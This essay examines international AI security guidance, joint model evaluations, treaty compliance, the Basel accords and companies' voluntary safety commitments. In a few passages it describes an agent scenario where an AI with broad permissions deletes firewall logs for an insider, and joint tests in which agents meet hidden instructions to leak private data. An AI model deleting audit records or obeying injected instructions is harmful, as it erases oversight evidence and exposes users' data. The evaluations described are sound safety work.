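The most serious objection is that developers still gain by ignoring the guidance. In the example, a developer that skips the aligned tests saves $2,580,000 and launches six weeks sooner. When two developers compete, guidance can make careful development cheaper and still leave each of them better off skipping the tests. A common rule with a large enough penalty would change that. The agencies acknowledge that following their "secure by design" principles takes significant resources, but argue that it avoids costly redesigns later. That may well be true, but a company may not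 care much about avoiding a later redesign if it fears losing its market soon.

### Low common ground and ageing advice

Another objection is that shared guidance includes only what every agency will accept. The 2023 text partly supports this. Its advice is to release models only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but it doesn't list tests or set a minimum score, so each developer decides what is appropriate. The text is vague partly because no single list of tests would suit both a spam filter and a frontier model. But vague advice is also easier for 23 agencies to sign and for the companies that helped write it to accept.

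Later guidance covers narrower subjects and often has fewer countries behind it. In January 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre led guidance on using AI systems securely, and CISA (2024) lists agencies from Germany, Israel and Japan among the partners. That April, CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) named agencies from only the five countries that share intelligence as the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). In May 2025, four of the five issued guidance on protecting the data that developers use to train and run AI, according to CyberExperts' *Global powers unite to fortify AI models against cyber threats*. ExecutiveGov also mentions 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

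Six agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued the strictest advice in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision. It recommends using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them unrestricted access.

One of its scenarios shows why. A company gives an agent broad permission to install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have recorded an attack.

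The Five Eyes may have issued tougher advice on their own because they have worked together for decades and find it quicker to write without sixteen other agencies. The pattern also fits the explanation that agencies can agree on tough advice only in a small group, but it doesn't show that any country refused to sign.

The agent guidance also asks organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). A company that follows this may have staff approving payments by hand while a rival's agents approve them overnight. The agencies observe that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Those organisations deployed agents before this advice was issued, and many would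 now have to undo some of that work to comply.

Guidance may also keep early practices in use after they are outdated. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The 2023 guidelines covered AI that takes actions only briefly, mainly advising developers to restrict what it can do, and detailed joint advice on agents came two and a half years later.

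Still, the broad principles remain useful. Least privilege, which means giving a system or person only the access a task requires, is recommended in the 2023 guidance and is central to the 2026 advice. It would have stopped the agent from deleting the logs. Detailed requirements, such as how long to run a test, are much more likely to go out of date.

### From advice to standards, contracts and law

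Advice is harder to ignore once it is turned into requirements that an auditor can check. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has written such requirements, starting from the 2023 guidelines and the UK government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI. It completed them in April 2025 as a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries and turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

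techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* dates the release to December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. The standard has 13 principles. They cover a system's whole life, including its end, when a company has to decide what to do with an old model and its data.

ETSI has also mapped the requirements to the EU's AI Act, to a cybersecurity profile from the US standards institute NIST and to Singapore's AI security guidelines. A mapping matches each requirement in one text to its counterpart in another, so a developer can see which evidence it can reuse. This is a modest version of the common core test in the example. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promises businesses lower compliance costs but gives no figures. The saving is plausible, but its size depends on whether regulators accept the same evidence, and a mapping does not oblige them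 to.

Customers can use contracts to press suppliers to follow the standard. The 2023 guidelines already advise companies to hold their AI suppliers to the standards they apply to their other software, and to be ready to switch suppliers for critical systems if one falls short. If a hospital writes EN 304 223 into a contract, a supplier that ignores it can lose the sale or end up in court. This works less well against a frontier developer with few competitors, since a hospital that wants the best model may drop the clause. A contract for a finished product may also not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

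Legal backing could give the ETSI standard more effect. ETSI presents it as support for the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, especially those for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Under EU law, a company that follows a standard officially listed under a regulation is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation, so a company that follows it may still have to convince a regulator in some other way that it complies. A separate committee of European standards bodies is writing the standards that will underpin the Act.

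A standard's publication is easier to track than its uptake. Estonia's version of the ETSI standard took effect on 31 December 2025, and Serbia published its version on 31 March 2026, but these dates do not show whether any developer in either country has changed its practices. ETSI's article does not report how many companies follow the standard.

Researchers could find part of the answer without inside access to developers. The 2023 guidelines recommend that developers publish each model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Researchers could count how many openly released models came with hashes before and after November 2023. They would have to account for some hosting sites generating hashes automatically, and a rise could also have other causes, such as customers asking for hashes.

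### Joint tests by the network of AI institutes

Countries can harmonise how they test models as well as what they ask of developers. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

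The network has published three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger exercise in February 2025 examined whether safeguards hold in different languages and how well AI models grade other models' answers compared with human graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes part of that exercise. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. Adan and colleagues found no later one.

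The agent test shows how much countries must settle before they can trust each other's results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part of the test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. People and two other AI models then judged the same runs for whether the agent had behaved safely.

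The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. These are poor scores, but each model had only one run in each language. The institutes were mainly interested in the testing methods.

The grading results are more useful for harmonisation. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. If one country used AI judges and its neighbour used people, a model could pass in the first and fail in the second for the same behaviour. Mutual recognition would then give developers a reason to have their models tested in the country that used AI judges, even though both countries had adopted the same test.

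Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A shared test needs a single answer, and countries with different privacy laws might reasonably give different ones.

Language is another obstacle. The larger model passed 57.1 per cent of the tasks in English but only 47.4 per cent in Farsi. The Canadian team suspected that both models were also less able to carry out harmful tasks in Farsi, because their tools failed more often. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A country that recognised another's English test would miss this, which is a good reason to keep the local tests in the example even though they cost more.

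The UK led the other part, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of three members that ran the tests, along with the British and Australian institutes. The three gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts on the easier set of puzzles and 40 per cent of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

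Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn, however, that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do. If a regulator had concluded in 2025 that 2.5 million tokens was enough and written that limit into a rule, a later model that needed 4 million to break into a system might have passed the test. The worry about freezing early practice seems fully justified here, but a rule could avoid the problem by requiring testers to raise the limit until the results stop improving.

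To check another country's results, a country also needs to be able to run the test itself. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. It is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted to. A country in that position could still declare another's tests equivalent to its own, but it would rely heavily on trust.

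The United States did not take part in the agent test, but it remains a member of the network and hosted it in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a new name and mandate there. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the network's coordinator. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said its AI centre would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and high standards of measurement in the network. The two aims can coincide, since American developers would gain from a test that many countries accept.

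The members completed their first shared guidance on testing shortly before they met in Seoul in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. It builds on an American draft and is meant for outside evaluators, with more work on agents to follow. Evaluators who follow it should produce results that regulators in other countries can use, but it does not oblige any developer to give evaluators a model to test.

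## Binding and non-binding agreements compared

Neither the joint security guidelines nor the testing network's advice obliges a developer to do anything. Making such texts binding could remedy this, but the effect would depend on their other terms, because a legally binding agreement can still leave states free to do more or less as they like.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given others, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps write further rules.

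Governments can raise the obligation of a promise to test AI models before release by putting it in a treaty, its precision by naming the tests and a pass mark, and its delegation by letting a court decide whether a model passed. They can do any one of these without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise, but gave almost no authority to anyone outside the governments that joined. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise.

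None of the three dimensions measures how demanding an agreement is. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration could have the same content as a treaty.

The table places four AI texts on these dimensions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Low | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe convention | High for states that ratify, once it is in force | Low | Low |
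| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | High for the Act, low for the code | Moderate for the Act, higher for the code | High |
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Low | Low |

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary from a British research programme, lists five principles, including "robustness, security and safety". A government could require three months of testing or none and still claim to honour that principle. The OECD's definition of AI has had a more visible effect. K4DD reports that countries have adopted it widely, and the AI Act uses a very similar one. Countries can agree on a definition more easily because they give up little by sharing one.

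The Bletchley Declaration is low on all three dimensions, which puts it in the same class as the Group of Seven in Abbott and colleagues' table. The Paris Declaration is a little more precise because the developers who signed it promised shutdown mechanisms.

The AI Act is a European Union law rather than a treaty, and it applies directly to companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are broad, as were Europe's early competition rules, which Abbott and colleagues describe as mostly imprecise. The European courts and the Commission built those rules into a detailed body of law. The Commission also has strong powers under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows it to fine these developers up to 3 per cent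 of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Its chapter on safety and security explains how a developer should write a safety framework, assess risks and report to the Commission's AI Office. The code is formally as voluntary as the Seoul commitments, but ignoring it is riskier because developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to prove it some other way.

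### The Council of Europe convention

The convention is legally binding, but its wording is loose and its institutions are weak. Governments that join must adopt measures to identify and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people remedies when AI systems violate their rights. They must require testing before a system is first used, but only where appropriate. They report to a conference of the parties, and no international court hears complaints under the convention.

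The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party chooses whether to apply the same principles to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records three such choices. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. All three could comply while imposing very different requirements on developers, so the convention does little to stop countries from undercutting one another.

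The convention also has large exemptions. CAIDP describes it as covering the entire lifecycle of AI systems, but it excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's work on an unreleased model, where rivals might be tempted to cut corners, could therefore be exempt.

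Only the European Union has ratified the convention so far. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. None of the Union's member states has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Kris Yotam's wiki describes a waiting period after the last ratification. If that ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

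Weak treaties can become stronger. Abbott and colleagues class the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as binding but imprecise, with little delegation, much like the AI convention. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise rules on ozone-damaging chemicals. The AI convention could develop in the same way, but a protocol needs parties willing to accept more precise rules, and so far only one has ratified the convention itself.

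### The case for non-binding texts

Non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt, and K4DD argues that they attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a two-day summit, whereas legislators took until 2024 to adopt the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI covers all 194 of its member states, about nine times the number of parties that have signed the convention. Companies can also sign declarations, as they did in Paris, but only states and organisations of states can join the convention.

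K4DD goes further and suggests that the UNESCO recommendation is, at least in theory, one of the most effective mechanisms because it has been widely adopted. But a country that gives up nothing by joining has shown very little about what it will do next. The World Health Organization's code of practice on recruiting health workers is a discouraging precedent. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, four years after the code's adoption, most key informants in four high-income countries had seen no significant policy or regulatory change as a direct result of it. Informants had said much the same after eleven months.

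International nurse recruitment resembles a race between AI developers, because a rich country that stops hiring nurses from poor countries may simply leave them for its neighbours to hire. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and there was no binding treaty on the subject for comparison.

Non-binding texts are also easier to revise, which suits a fast-moving technology. The OECD could update its principles without parliamentary ratification. But treaties can be flexible too. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaties that put technical matters in an annex, which the parties can change by a vote. An AI treaty could put its list of tests in such an annex. Easy revision also lets a party under competitive pressure weaken a promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

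Some people favour non-binding texts because governments may promise more in them. A government that faces a penalty for breaking a treaty will promise only what it is sure it can deliver, say two weeks of testing for every new model. If it risks only embarrassment, it may promise eight weeks and manage five. That breaks the promise, but each model still gets three more weeks of testing than under the treaty.

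But the same government might promise eight weeks and deliver one. Its rivals can't tell in advance whether it will keep its promise, so the promise gives them little reason to slow down. That weakness may be tolerable in an agreement on, say, sharing research, but it is much worse in one meant to prevent a race to the bottom, because that agreement has to change what rivals expect of each other.

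### The case for binding ones

A binding promise should be easier to believe because breaking it has worse consequences. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built such defences without a treaty, the United States would have responded with its own defences or another suitable move. Building them in breach of the treaty would have provoked general hostility and put cooperation at risk for a long time.

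But states can often avoid an open breach by interpreting the treaty in their own favour. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that the tests comply with the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against intricate internal rules. Officials applied these rules conscientiously, so the treaty did constrain the programme. But the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer ever approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. If an AI treaty required tests before "release", a developer's lawyers might conclude that giving a model to a thousand business customers was a trial rather than a release.

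Treaties can also help governments defend their regulations in court. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packaging before an international tribunal and lost. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was crucial to Uruguay's defense. A small country that required AI developers to run expensive tests might benefit from similar support. The article also warns that treaty negotiations are expensive, that they can fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that any benefits come relatively late. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for tobacco because AI changes faster than cigarettes, which were much the same in 2003 as in 1993.

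A treaty is also supposed to outlast the government that joined it, but a signature without ratification does little to ensure this. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, a new administration took office four months later, and the country has not ratified it. Even ratification does not bind a country permanently. The United States lawfully withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. Domestic law may be harder to undo than a pledge, because repealing it usually takes a vote in the legislature, but legislators can still vote to delay it, as they did when the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

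The argument closest to the race-to-the-bottom concern comes from biosecurity. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that a binding treaty would make every provider of synthetic genetic material follow the same rules, such as screening orders. Without one, an unregulated provider anywhere could become a safe haven. It concedes that governments are unlikely to agree easily on new obligations in the present political climate. A treaty also binds only its members, and China, which has promoted a separate AI organisation based in Shanghai, has not signed the Council of Europe convention.

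### Whether good compliance is good news

Treaties have no clear record, which makes it harder to choose between binding and non-binding texts. Chayes and Chayes think that states generally try to keep their promises, although they present this as a useful working assumption that nobody can prove. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes discover what those interests are while negotiating. Once a treaty exists, officials tend to follow it because bureaucracies habitually follow rules, and because deciding each time whether to comply would take a lot of time and effort.

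Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fall short of their treaty commitments, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, the change takes time, or the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, rather than because they decided to cheat. For example, a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes legislation, expertise and money. A government that promised to have every frontier model tested would first have to find people who know how to test them. On this view, a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

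Downs and colleagues answered this school of thought in 1996. They accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in most treaties, but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. The numbers are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States may likewise be choosing treaties they can keep without enforcement.

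They illustrate the point with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and consider a treaty to cut them. Either country could cheat for one period, after which the other would punish it by suspending the treaty for a number of periods, T. Let C be what a country gains per period when both comply, D what it gains in a period when it cheats, and N what it gains with no treaty. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

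D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) × (C − N)

The left side is the extra gain from cheating once. The right side is what the cheater loses during the punishment, where δ is how much a country values the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which makes the sum in brackets about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for one that never ends.

In their model, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern is plausible for AI. An agreement to add a day of testing would need hardly any enforcement, while one to hold back a finished model for six months would need a great deal.

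The historical evidence mostly fits. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty, would have allowed the superpowers' arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, so it is a weaker precedent for AI than people often assume, although later rounds of the ozone agreements went further. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and several of the great powers that negotiated it broke it. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced.

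As countries deepened their trade agreements, they also strengthened enforcement. Under earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. Governments removed this veto when they created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, so now only a unanimous vote can block a ruling.

Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than two decades, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged many times the legal amount. From 1978, governments required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Checking whether a ship has the right tanks is much easier than catching it discharging oil, which supports Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The case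 suggests that openness and penalties work best together.

Downs and colleagues admit that a few arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

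*On Compliance* appeared three years before their article but contains a partial reply to it. Chayes and Chayes expected that states doubtful about compliance would often settle for looser agreements. They argued that people are too quick to dismiss these as the lowest common denominator, because a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. If so, a shallow AI declaration could be worth having for what it leads to, but anyone who defends a weak text this way should be able to say what the next step would be and when to expect it.

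The criticism of compliance as a measure may also have gone too far. In a draft chapter, Putnam (2019) argues that researchers who stopped studying compliance made it harder to see how law affects behaviour. A developer's record of keeping its promises is useful if one also knows what the developer would have done without them.

What developers and governments want determines which school is the better guide to AI. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if few regulatory problems are prisoners' dilemmas. If the race between AI developers is not a prisoners' dilemma, clear wording and good information might be enough to sustain an agreement.

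### What 224 studies of treaties found

The most systematic evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), who collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

The researchers searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders. They kept only quantitative studies of the effects of treaties with more than two parties. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed planned comparisons by policy area, enforcement, number of countries and study design. This makes it less likely that the researchers chose comparisons because they looked interesting.

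Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policy makers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child associated it with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

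Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement as ways of holding states to account. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed promise. This favours Downs and colleagues, though not decisively, because states may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their intentions could explain the better results.

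Treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries also seemed to have weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators water down the terms to accommodate everyone. If that is right, the wide membership that K4DD treats as an advantage of non-binding texts may also weaken their terms.

More surprisingly, studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing a treaty may change how governments behave before it takes legal effect. If so, the Council of Europe convention may already have had some of its effect, even though it isn't in force. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

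The review has important limits. The researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, so that they could compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. But a very large study of a tiny effect can score higher than a small study of a large one. When a treaty shows no measurable effect, the reason may be a lack of good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for some treaties. It may also be easier to show that a trade treaty increased trade than that a security treaty prevented a war.

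The review also covers only treaties, so it can't show whether non-binding agreements do better or worse. Poirier and Hoffman say that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is reasonable advice for someone drafting an AI treaty, but it doesn't justify replacing the treaty with a declaration, which would usually have no enforcement either.

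### The Basel accords

The Basel accords on bank capital are the strongest evidence that an agreement can work without being binding. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that have no legal force. Yet more than a hundred countries adopted some form of its first accord, from 1988.

The 1988 Basel accord addressed a problem much like the one AI developers describe. Capital is the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. The more of it a bank must hold, the safer the bank is and the less it can lend. A bank with $8 billion in capital can make $100 billion of ordinary business loans if the minimum is 8 per cent, or $200 billion if it is 4 per cent. In the 1980s American banks complained that they were being undercut by Japanese rivals, which held less capital against their loans. The accord set a common minimum of 8 per cent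 of risk-weighted assets.

Countries followed the accord for reasons that had little to do with international law. The United States and Britain had agreed on a joint standard in 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York or London had to worry that the two countries would apply it to them. Investors could also compare banks' capital ratios and demand better terms from weak banks. Governments also had reason to want safer banks, since their taxpayers might have to rescue failing ones. And each country wrote the standard into its own rules, so its supervisor could penalize banks that ignored it. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the accord was low on obligation but high on precision. They note that countries sometimes use such agreements for standards that each has reason to follow as long as it expects the others to do so.

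Even so, wide adoption did not guarantee success. Negotiators allowed Japanese banks to count part of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the standard easier to meet. Later versions did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks that met the minimum needed rescuing. An AI agreement would also be harder to police in this way, because investors can easily compare two banks' capital ratios, but there is no accepted measure of how safe a model is.

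Leading countries can be slow to adopt international standards, as the United States has been with the latest Basel standards. The Basel Committee finished them in 2017, but American regulators did not propose rules to adopt them until July 2023. The regulators started again on 19 March 2026, after what Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) calls nearly three years of controversy. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the new package as a second full attempt to put the 2017 standards into effect, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that it formally rescinds the 2023 proposal. According to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), overall capital levels may fall modestly under the new proposals but would stay well above their levels before the financial crisis.

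Other countries did not want their banks to go first, and they had reason to expect that their rivals would be late, so they delayed as well. In January 2025 the Bank of England put off its version of the standards until January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Union, which had already adopted most of the package, twice postponed the part on trading risks so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. None of these governments renounced the agreement or broke any law by waiting.

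## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether an AI company has kept a safety promise than whether a bank meets the Basel minimum. The largest developers have been making such promises to governments since July 2023, but researchers have thoroughly checked only the earliest promises.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration wanted companies to act immediately while it worked on regulation. These were promises to one government, but nine of the sixteen companies also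 signed the international commitments in Seoul, which partly overlap with them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' own words. They scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total. They used only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

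Two of the researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the pledges themselves, in which companies promise things like "advancing privacy" with no standard for what would be enough. If two people who have studied the text closely disagree on about a quarter of the items, a company can probably find a reading that suits it.

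The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Anthropic scored 80. Apple scored lowest, with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | One thing a company had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 35% | Outside experts had tested the model |
| Sharing information | 53% | It told the government more than it told the public |
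| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Only staff who needed the weights could reach them |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 34% | It offered rewards for finding flaws |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | It had a reliable way to mark them |
| Public reporting | 64% | It published the model's limitations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | It gave its trust and safety team resources or authority |
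| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | It supported training for students or workers |

Wang and colleagues' summary and detailed scores disagree on model weights. The summary gives an average of 17 per cent and lists eleven companies with zero, including Palantir. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies with zero. Either average is the lowest of the eight.

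The best score, for the commitment to mark sound and images produced by models, is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and so met most of the commitment automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, which is still good.

### Why a zero may mean silence

Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, was a promise to publish what the companies were doing. A company could keep any of the others without disclosing it and score zero on Wang and colleagues' scale. For example, a developer that keeps its model weights on machines with no internet connection and limits access to six people might keep these measures secret to avoid helping thieves. It would then get the same score as a developer that leaves its weights on a shared drive.

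Still, companies can disclose something about how they protect weights without helping thieves, since at least one had published evidence for each of the three indicators. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the zeros on outside reports of flaws, because a reward for finding flaws only works if people have heard of it. Wang and colleagues found no sign of such a reward covering AI systems at eight of the sixteen companies. Those eight zeros probably reflect inaction, whereas the zeros for weights mostly reflect how little companies disclose.

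Some zeros also reflect pledges that were a poor fit for the company. Several signatories do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. In addition, the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. A company whose models never passed that threshold could argue that it had made no promises about them.

A score of 1 can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for any constructive step, even if the same company was also doing something that worked against it. The companies' true performance may therefore be below 53 per cent.

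### Why the scores do not show an effect

Even perfect information about compliance would not show whether the pledges changed what companies did. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would surely have advertised that anyway.

The scores also don't separate what companies did before signing from what they did afterwards. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for further evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn points for a practice it had adopted before signing.

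Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, but they did compare early signatories with later ones. The July 2023 group averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the pledges better. This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described for treaties, and it means that a high score may reflect which companies signed first more than the effect of signing.

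Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so it may have improved its members' conduct. But its six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have more staff to document their work than most of the other companies.

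### Who published a framework after Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 made a more demanding promise. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain in its safety framework how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories.

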